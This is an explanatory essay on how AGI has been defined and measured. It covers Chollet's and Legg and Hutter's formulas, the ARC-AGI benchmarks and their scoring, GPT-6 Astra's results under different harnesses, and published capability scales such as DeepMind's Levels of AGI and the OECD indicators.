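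Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only valid one, and he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when all one wants is for the system to do the task. A patient, for example, wants a surgeon who operates well and cares little how many years of practice it took. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker agrees that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

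### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already tried to define intelligence for any agent whatever, including animals and machines quite unlike people. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

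Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or anything else that responds to the agent's actions and sometimes gives it a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments a computer could simulate whose rewards add up to no more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others.

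Two of Legg and Hutter's examples are enough for a small calculation. In the switching game, the agent presses one of two buttons in each round and earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if it presses a different button from last time. In the slide game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide, which earns $2^{-k-4}$ in round $k$, or climb, which earns nothing. After a climb, it slides down in the next round whatever it does and earns that round's $2^{-k}$.

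A short-sighted agent that only ever considers the next reward switches every time in the first game and earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, a total of 1/2. On the slide it rests for ever and earns 1/16. A stubborn agent always presses the same button, which earns nothing in the switching game but happens to mean "climb" on the slide, where it earns 1/3. If the shortest descriptions of the two games take 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The short-sighted agent then scores

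$$\tfrac18\times\tfrac12+\tfrac1{32}\times\tfrac1{16}\approx 0.064,$$

and the stubborn one about 0.010.

The bit lengths depend on the "reference machine" that runs the programs, which is roughly the choice of programming language. If the slide took 3 bits and the switching game 5, the stubborn agent, which learns nothing, would win by 0.042 to 0.023. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can change the ranking, but expect it to make little difference for highly intelligent agents tested across very many environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects their reason for giving simple environments more weight, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation of what one has seen.

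Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real agent. Confirming that a description of an environment is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some programs keep running, and no general method can tell in advance which of them will eventually produce the right output. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Chollet's quantities also depend on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. A practical test has to sample environments instead. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) takes this approach. The AGI Society lists a similar test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and adapts to agents of different speeds.

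Universal intelligence rewards fast learning to some extent. An agent that began switching only in round 5 would earn 1/16 in the switching game instead of 1/2. But the score doesn't depend on where an ability came from, so an agent programmed to switch would score the same as one that worked this out at once. Under Chollet's formula, the pre-programmed agent would get almost no credit, because it would have almost nothing left to work out.

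### From still puzzles to games

Since Chollet could not measure priors directly, he tried to make them equal across solvers. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which he published with his paper, require only the knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with: that objects persist and collide, that agents pursue goals, and how small numbers and basic geometry work. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. The solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. Each puzzle has its own rule, and neither the solver nor its developer should have seen the test puzzles before.

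Chollet first checked human ability on only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each task. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), researchers later tested 316 people on 400 of the puzzles and found that the ones that are hard for people are not generally the ones that are hard for AI systems.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a harder set of tasks in the same format, designed to resist programs that try huge numbers of possible rules. The tasks combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. For example, a key at the top of a grid might pair each number of holes with a colour, so the solver must count the holes in every shape below and recolour it to match. In testing, more than 400 untrained people took about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

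ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the keys or the goal. In a game called tu93, the player must find a way through a maze-like space and discover along the way that it contains guards and moving patrols. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the format changed because static puzzles test reasoning about what is already in view, while games also require exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal.

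| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner, searching through possible rules | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry, training further during the test | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner, from Nvidia | 24% |
| August 2025 | ARC-AGI-3 preview | Competition winner, from Tufa Labs | 12.6% |
| Spring 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
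| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The competition scores understate progress on the two older benchmarks, because commercial reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 at the end of 2024, scored much higher. But some of that progress may come from training on ARC puzzles or similar ones rather than from faster learning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as bare numbers, referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is the colour code of the ARC puzzles, and the instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on millions of correct solutions. To make such training harder, the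 Foundation published only 25 of its 135 games and made the other 110 deliberately different from them.

### The ARC-AGI-3 score

The score depends on how many actions a player needs to complete each level the first time. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the system needs $a_l$, the level score is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level the system does not complete scores zero. (The printed formula allows a level score of up to 132%, though the accompanying text puts the maximum at 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

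$$\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

The first term prevents a system from making up for missing levels by playing the others very efficiently. A system that completes the first three of five levels in as many actions as a human gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, and one that takes twice as many actions on those levels gets 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games. To save money, the Foundation stops a run once the system has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

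To set the baseline, the Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each. It kept only games that at least two of the ten completed in full. When the Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard. A typical person might not be able to solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the Foundation uses the higher of the two middle values, so when only two people finished, the one who took more actions sets the baseline.

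A score of 100% is better than a typical participant would achieve. Someone who finished every level but used 20% more actions than the baseline on each would score only 69%. On the other hand, the Foundation paid people $5 for each game they completed, with nothing extra for using few actions, and asked them to stop after about 20 minutes, so they had reason to try things out quickly. A machine loses no points for thinking before it moves, because only actions count.

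The rule also measures only part of what Chollet's definition requires. The number of actions is a fair substitute for experience within the game, but the score doesn't include priors. A model that had trained on a million similar games might need very few actions, and it would then get a full score despite scoring lower under Chollet's formula. The private games reduce this problem but don't remove it.

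### GPT-6 Astra's result

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on 55 games that the public has never seen. The Foundation ran the model at six settings for how much it reasons before acting, each with two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
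| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, who were probably better players than the average participant. ARC Prize had expected that machines would still need many more actions than people even when they could finish the games. Instead, once a leading model figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept compact notes in a notation it had made up, recording, for example, which parts of a mechanism to lengthen or shorten and in what order.

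The run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, or $475 a game. People received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the bonus.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* raises a doubt about the higher figure, because OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. Two researchers at Stanford attributed such changes to rerunning tests with small adjustments and reporting the best result. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's table, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of the six settings. Choosing the best setting is a poor habit, but here it added only 1.3 points, while the choice of harness added at least 35 points at every setting.

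### Is the model or the whole system being graded?

A language model normally remembers nothing between requests except what the surrounding software sends back to it. With the Standard harness, Astra could write notes to itself after each move but lost the rest of its reasoning. A good chess player who had to leave the room after every move, and remembered only what was on a notecard, could still play to some extent but would spend much of the game working things out again. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had built for the model, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed conversations that grew too long for it to process. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it needed 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) with the Adapter.

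When it launched the benchmark, the Foundation refused to use any harness for official scores, because people can build their own intelligence into one. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness designed at Duke University with a few public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter is different, since OpenAI's features are not specific to these games and the scores hold up across 55 unseen ones. The Foundation now publishes results with both harnesses.

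Burnell and colleagues would grade the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how its parts work and because people use it as a whole. They acknowledge that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Under their rule that people and machines get the same tools, the Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, who kept their train of thought between moves without any help. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since it gives all of them the same minimal interface. Astra's score of 99.9% therefore measures the model together with OpenAI's memory features, while its 62.7% measures how well it manages with its own notes.

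ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too. That is reasonable to want from a model, but it is a strange requirement for general intelligence, because nobody tests people by erasing their thoughts after every move. Astra's results with a third harness, which let it write and run its own programs, are harder to compare with human results because the human players had no such tools. For tu93, Astra wrote a small software library that included a maze solver and a program to predict the patrols.

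Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. The Foundation had concluded that perception was not the obstacle, because the Duke harness let a model solve games from the same data. If perception matters more than the Foundation thought, part of Astra's advantage over earlier models could come from better recognition of objects in a grid of 4,096 cells.

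### Does each new version move the finish line?

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, although some executives took its release as AGI's arrival. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test only a small part of that ability. Each has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, whereas a new employee must handle vague instructions and colleagues who change their minds. *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends that benchmark designers show how well scores predict success at real tasks, and the early evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. Live Science reports that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index and fell in that company's ranking for office work.

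Critics can reply that this argument has been made before. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever a machine learnt to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics said that it was not thinking. Chollet answered in 2019 that those critics were often right, because the intelligence in a chess program belongs to the people who wrote it. His answer works much less well for Astra, because ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to measure learning itself, on games that the developers had not seen. The Foundation had said that a system would beat the benchmark by matching human efficiency on those games.

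However, the Foundation did not change its criterion after the fact. Months before Astra's release, *ARC-AGI-3* described the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI, called that gap a moving target and said that new versions would be necessary. Failing a test in such a series can show that a system is not yet AGI, because it means the system lacks an ability to learn something most people learn in minutes. Passing shows only that the system has closed that particular gap.

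But the Foundation cannot then treat a low score as a measure of how far models are from AGI. It said that its leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, and in the spring of 2026 the best score was 0.5%. If that score meant AGI was far away, the score of 99.9% reached less than six months later should mean it is near. The Foundation chooses tasks because current systems fail at them, so a low score at launch is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence of how long scores will stay low.

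The ARC-AGI series has no rule for when to stop. An obvious rule would be to consider the gap between people and machines closed when designers who try hard can no longer find tasks that ordinary people learn quickly and machines do not. Each new version would then be a fair attempt to find another such task. ARC Prize is also considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Few people could pass either, so a machine that failed them might still learn as well as a person does. Using these tests to decide whether a system is AGI would therefore raise the standard above ordinary human learning.

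## How do the published scales of levels work?

A scale can put ordinary human ability and exceptional ability at different levels, so a harder test need not change what counts as AGI. The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which grades a system by how it compares with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Google DeepMind has not decided how many tasks count as "most", so the same system could be rated Competent or only Emerging. OpenAI, several researchers and an intergovernmental organisation have also produced scales. The scales rank different things, so a system at level 3 on one could be at almost any level on another.

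### DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues published the Levels of AGI in 2023 and revised the paper in September 2025. They compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not be conscious or think like a person.
2. It should cover both generality and performance.
3. It should require cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
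4. It should concern a system's potential, not its deployment.
5. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if software cannot easily mark them.
6. The definition should describe a path with several stages instead of a single endpoint.

The result is a grid with levels of performance in its rows and two columns for generality, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
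|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
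| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

Emerging is measured against unskilled people and Competent against skilled ones, so the Emerging band is much wider for some tasks than for others. In programming, it stretches from someone who has never written a program to someone just below the median programmer. It is narrow for noticing that a friend is annoyed, because nearly every adult can do that.

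The placings in the table are approximate, and some do not follow the rule closely. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but the rule requires it to beat 90% of skilled illustrators. They also say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write good enough instructions for it. The higher grade fits their fourth principle, which concerns potential, while the lower one fits their fifth, which they take to mean that benchmarks should approximate performance in actual use.

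They also leave open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, including AI tools. They would prefer to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, an accountant in the comparison group could use a chatbot. The median accountant would then improve with each new chatbot, and an older system could drop a level without getting any worse.

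### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system enters a level by reaching that level's percentile on most cognitive tasks. Suppose an evaluator sorts the tasks into ten families, and a system's percentiles in them are 99, 95, 92, 90, 75, 60, 55, 52, 40 and 20. It reaches the Expert threshold in four families and the Competent threshold in eight. Its level then depends on the share of families that the evaluator requires:

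| Share required | Score that decides | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 (fourth highest) | Expert |
| 60% | 60 (sixth highest) | Competent |
| 80% | 52 (eighth highest) | Competent |
| 90% | 40 (ninth highest) | Emerging |

In general, one arranges the $n$ percentiles from highest to lowest, $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_n$. If the required share is $q$, the level depends only on

$$p_k, \qquad k=\lceil qn\rceil,$$

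where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. An improvement from 60 to 89 in one family would not change the system's level at any of these shares. An improvement from 40 to 50 would make it Competent under the 90% rule.

The system's level also depends on how the evaluator divides tasks into families. The system reaches the 90th percentile in 4 families out of 10, which few people would call "most". If each of those four families were split in two, for example mathematics into algebra and geometry, and the halves kept the same percentiles, the system would reach the 90th percentile in 8 families out of 14, or 57%. A simple majority rule would then make the same system an Expert.

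Morris and colleagues do not specify the share. In one passage, they say that a system that passes the majority of a future benchmark at some level can be assumed to be at that level. Soon afterwards, they say the share will probably be very high, though not 100%, because individual people are also uneven but still generally intelligent. If "very high" means 90%, the system in the example is only Emerging, even though it beats nearly every skilled adult in its best family.

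They also ask whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory and were the family with the score of 20, the system could not be Competent, whatever the share. This rule seems sensible because the grid's general column explicitly includes learning new skills, but somebody would have to draw up the list of compulsory tasks.

No benchmark for the levels existed when the paper appeared. Morris and colleagues want a "living" benchmark, to which testers keep adding tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, the laboratory that wrote the framework. The laboratory could therefore influence the grade of its own models, or a competitor's, by changing the scale.

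### Gradings since 2023, and Legg's minimal AGI

Morris and colleagues rated chatbots Emerging in September 2023. They judged the leading language models Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. The mathematics example is now outdated, since GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

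Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, still described systems from around 2024 as only Emerging on DeepMind's scale, but did not test any. Shane Legg, who helped design the scale, gave a more recent opinion in Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025). He saw "a lot more than sparks" of AGI in current systems, but thought they had not reached what he calls minimal AGI. He said they were poor at learning new skills over a long period and at some visual reasoning. For example, a system might judge a blue car to be smaller than a red one because the blue car was further away. Neither opinion covers the models of 2026.

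Legg defines a minimal AGI as a system that can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He would first test a system on a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would have a couple of months to look for any other cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The team could also examine the system's inner workings. If the team found no such task, Legg would accept the system as AGI for most practical purposes. His test has a stopping rule, which the ARC-AGI series lacks, but the result depends on how hard the team looks.

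Morris and colleagues match Legg's definition of minimal AGI to Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale, but his test is stricter in one way and looser in another. It is stricter because it allows no failures, while Competent AGI requires success on only "most" tasks. It is looser because a typical adult cannot write a computer program, so a system that programs worse than almost every programmer could still be a minimal AGI. The same weakness would count against it on DeepMind's scale. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other.

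Legg uses "full AGI" to mean a system that can do everything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. This falls between DeepMind's top two levels, because a system better than 99% of physicists might still be unable to do what Einstein did, and one that could match Einstein would not outperform everybody. Legg's next level is superintelligence, which he says he has tried to define several times, always with significant problems.

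### What the other scales rank

The scales differ most in what a developer would have to improve to move a system up a level:

| Scale | What it ranks | What moves a system up |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance compared with skilled adults | A higher percentile on enough tasks |
| Minimal and full AGI | Coverage of human abilities | Closing every gap that testers can find, then matching the best people |
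| OpenAI's five stages | Kinds of work | Doing a new kind of work |
| AI Capability Indicators | Nine abilities, each separately | Reliably showing most features of the next level in one ability |
| Grades of generality | Breadth | Succeeding in more, and more varied, domains |

OpenAI's stages became public in July 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the company had shown them to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists five: Chatbots, which can converse; Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; Agents, which can take actions; Innovators, which can aid in invention; and Organizations, which can do the work of an organization. According to PYMNTS, a Reasoner should match a person with a doctorate, and an Agent can act for a user for several days. OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at the first stage and close to the second.

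A system may not acquire these abilities in order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, arguably helps people invent new medicines, as a fourth-stage system should, but it cannot hold a conversation. The stages are also vague. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers have no standard definition of an agent and that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties in theirs. "The work of an organization" could mean the work of a three-person bakery or of an airline. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI.

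Goldman (2024) noticed in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the stages don't include AGI by name. A system that acts for days but does mediocre work would be an Agent, the third stage, without meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people. AGI in the charter's sense therefore seems to lie above the third stage. Quartz reported that OpenAI's executives, who devised the stages, could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board.

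The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that also compares countries' school systems, published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. More than 50 experts spent five years on them. There are nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, AI must reliably show most of the features in its description, and experts use their judgement where no good tests exist. In November 2024 they gave these ratings:

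| Rating | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; vision; knowledge, learning and memory |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; handling objects; robotic intelligence |

The OECD explains that its experts put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels, which is partly why every rating is a 2 or a 3. A 3 therefore does not mean three fifths of human ability. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. The knowledge scale lists an end to hallucination (the invention of false information) at level 5, while the metacognition scale lists the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

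In its chapter on method, the OECD suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But the ratings describe the best AI of any kind, not a single system. For creativity, the example of level 3 was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while language models were typically at level 2. Nine different machines could therefore each reach level 5 on one scale without any of them being general. The same could happen in Nilsson's employment test. To test for AGI, the indicators would have to require one system to reach level 5 on all nine scales, and that system would also need a body.

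The OECD fairly criticizes DeepMind's top level because "better than every human" is abstract and hard to measure. Even the 99th percentile is hard to establish, since a sample of 100 skilled adults contains on average only one person above it. But the upper levels of the OECD's own indicators also lack good tests, and an expert's opinion that AI has reproduced every aspect of human creativity would be no easier to check.

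Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide generality more finely than DeepMind does. At their grade 1, a system masters one task, such as a game. At grade 2 it masters a set of related tasks, and at grade 3 it works in domains that need different mental abilities. At grade 4 it covers most human cognitive domains, and at grade 5 it covers all of them. They give AlphaGo a 1, a Waymo self-driving car a 2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3.

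These grades help distinguish systems that do a few related things from those that do many unrelated things, which DeepMind's grid does not do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes the same distinction by adding a "Broad" column between "Narrow" and "General". But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify how well a system must perform in a domain for that domain to count. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade for generality, although the second is much more capable. The difference appears only in the separate grades for autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and how much it can affect its surroundings.

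### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues hoped that levels of AGI would make discussion clearer, as the levels of driving automation did for self-driving cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers defines six driving levels, from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At level 4 it needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

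These levels describe how the work is divided between the driver and the car, not how well the car drives. A level 4 shuttle on a university campus is still at level 4 if it often brakes for shadows, and a level 2 car on a motorway may steer more smoothly. A manufacturer can also put the same software into two cars and give them different levels by telling the driver to supervise only one of them. The analogy therefore gives little support to a scale of skill, although the step from level 4 to level 5 does resemble an increase in generality, because the car must handle more kinds of road and weather.

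It fits DeepMind's separate scale of autonomy much better. That scale also runs from 0 to 5, and describes the roles of the person and the AI:

| Autonomy level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and has AI do routine parts |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when the person asks |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and AI work as equals |
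| 4: Expert | AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does parts of the task |
| 5: Agent | AI works without a person |

Morris and colleagues think that greater ability makes higher autonomy possible but does not require it. For example, even if every other car could drive itself, someone learning to drive would still need one that could not. They also note that a level 5 self-driving car would probably be an Exceptional or Superhuman *narrow* system, so a machine can be at the top of the driving scale without being general.

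*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from skill even more clearly. It defines five levels by the user's role, then shows how a developer could build one example agent at any of the five levels with the same model and tools. On this scale, autonomy is the developer's choice, so a high level is not evidence of skill.

Developers can also grant more autonomy than a system's ability justifies. Morris and colleagues expected fully autonomous assistants to need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. By 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as able to carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, although it was far below the 99th percentile on most tasks. The prediction concerned when such assistants would be likely to work well, so this example does not refute it. But one cannot infer a system's level of ability from how much its developer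 lets it do alone.

### Can one level describe a jagged system?

Two systems can be at the same level yet differ in the way that matters most to an employer. Suppose a second system is at the 55th percentile in all ten families of the earlier example. If "most" means 80%, both this system and the first, whose scores range from 99 to 20, are Competent. An employer could give the second system almost any task and expect slightly better than average work. The first would do some tasks brilliantly, but four out of five skilled adults would do better than it on its worst tasks.

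The same problem affects the link between levels and risks. Morris and colleagues want to identify the typical risks of each level, such as widespread job losses at Expert AGI, and concerns about human extinction mainly at Exceptional AGI and above. This could work well for a system with even abilities, but a jagged system rated Emerging might already have expert knowledge of one dangerous subject, and someone who looked only at its level would prepare for the wrong risks.

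The usual reply is that evaluators can report a profile alongside the level. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the model card, a document that developers publish with a model, should describe the model's mixture of levels. Legg similarly said on Google DeepMind's podcast that one cannot put such systems on a single dimension, and the cognitive framework that he and others at the company published in 2026 has no overall level. Separate ratings also have uses that a single level could not serve. For example, the OECD has used its indicators to estimate how exposed occupations are to AI, and found that some are most exposed to systems for language and reasoning and others to robots.

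One can also build the profile into the rule for entering a level. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes to test a system $\pi$ on several sets of tasks in each family $f$, such as memory or social interaction, and to record its worst result:

$$F_f(\pi)=\inf_{\mathcal{B}\in\mathcal{B}_f}F(\pi,\mathcal{B})$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_f$ is the collection of test sets for the family, $F(\pi,\mathcal{B})$ is the result on one of them, and "inf" means the lowest of these results. To enter level $\ell$, the system must reach a threshold $\theta_{f,\ell}$ in every family. If every threshold were the 50th percentile, the jagged system would fail because of its scores of 40 and 20, and the even one would pass. The designer may set a lower threshold where weakness matters less, but must say openly which abilities are essential.

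A level of this kind guarantees a minimum in every family, so an employer can learn much more from it than from "most tasks". However, like any rule based on the lowest score, it can place a very useful system low because of one weak ability. The profile is also still needed for safety. Morris and colleagues worry about a system that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning, but a system that acquired them in the opposite order could have the same level.

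## Are new names needed for the levels?

DeepMind's levels do not need new names. "Competent AGI" is already defined by a group of people, a percentile and a range of tasks, and another word would not settle how many tasks count as "most". A new name is useful when it marks something that no level does, such as whether a machine's work costs less than a person's, and several such terms exist. Some researchers would rather give up AGI as a goal, while some executives now use the term loosely for a period of history. Since September 2026, the United States government's official term for AI of every kind has been "Super Intelligence", although the legal definition of AI has not changed.

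### "AGI" with a level attached

Morris and colleagues keep the term "AGI" and put an adjective in front of it, so people who disagree about where AGI begins can still describe a system in the same way. For example, someone who thinks AGI begins at the median skilled adult and someone who thinks it begins at the 99th percentile can both call a system "Competent AGI" and disagree only about whether to call it simply "AGI". Legg's "minimal AGI" and "full AGI" have the same advantage.

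Adding an adjective to "AGI" works less well at the bottom of the scale. Morris and colleagues think that many earlier ideas of AGI correspond to Competent, the level above Emerging, so "Emerging AGI" seems to mean a system that is not yet AGI, just as a trainee pilot is not yet a pilot. But someone who sees the phrase in a headline could easily conclude that AGI has arrived. "Level 1" would be less vivid but less likely to mislead.

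DeepMind has already renamed one level, changing "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" in the 2025 revision of the paper. The entry rule is still the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo are still placed at this level, so readers of the 2023 version can substitute the new name for the old one. "Exceptional" suits a system that reviews contracts better than "Virtuoso", which suggests a violinist. But it is less distinctive, because a school might call the top tenth of its pupils exceptional, while this level requires the top hundredth. Readers can't tell where the threshold is from either word, so the change made little difference.

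### Terms for one property

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) used "high-level machine intelligence" for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness cost many times what people were paid to play, so even a perfect score at that price would not have met this definition. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had used the same name for a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, with no condition on cost. Like "AGI", the replacement term has therefore been used for two different thresholds.

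"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, made this more measurable in a 2020 draft report by requiring enough impact to speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% in under three. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later split the term into three grades, and they consider only the highest, "radically transformative AI", comparable to the industrial revolution. The meaning of this term, too, depends on whose definition a speaker is using.

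Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, finds "AGI" imprecise and loaded with science fiction. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) uses "powerful AI" instead, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. His description also includes speed and quantity, which most definitions of AGI leave out. He expects millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies running around the clock at ten times human speed would do as much work as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Amodei notes that much of that work would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and other people.

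In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman uses the term "artificial capable intelligence" for a stage between today's chatbots and AGI, at which a system can pursue a complex goal with very little oversight. His test requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million. To do this by selling goods online, the system would have to find a product that people want, negotiate with a manufacturer and run the advertising. This test is unusually definite, but the result depends on the market as well as the machine. If thousands of sellers had the same system, competition might reduce their profits so much that none reached $1 million.

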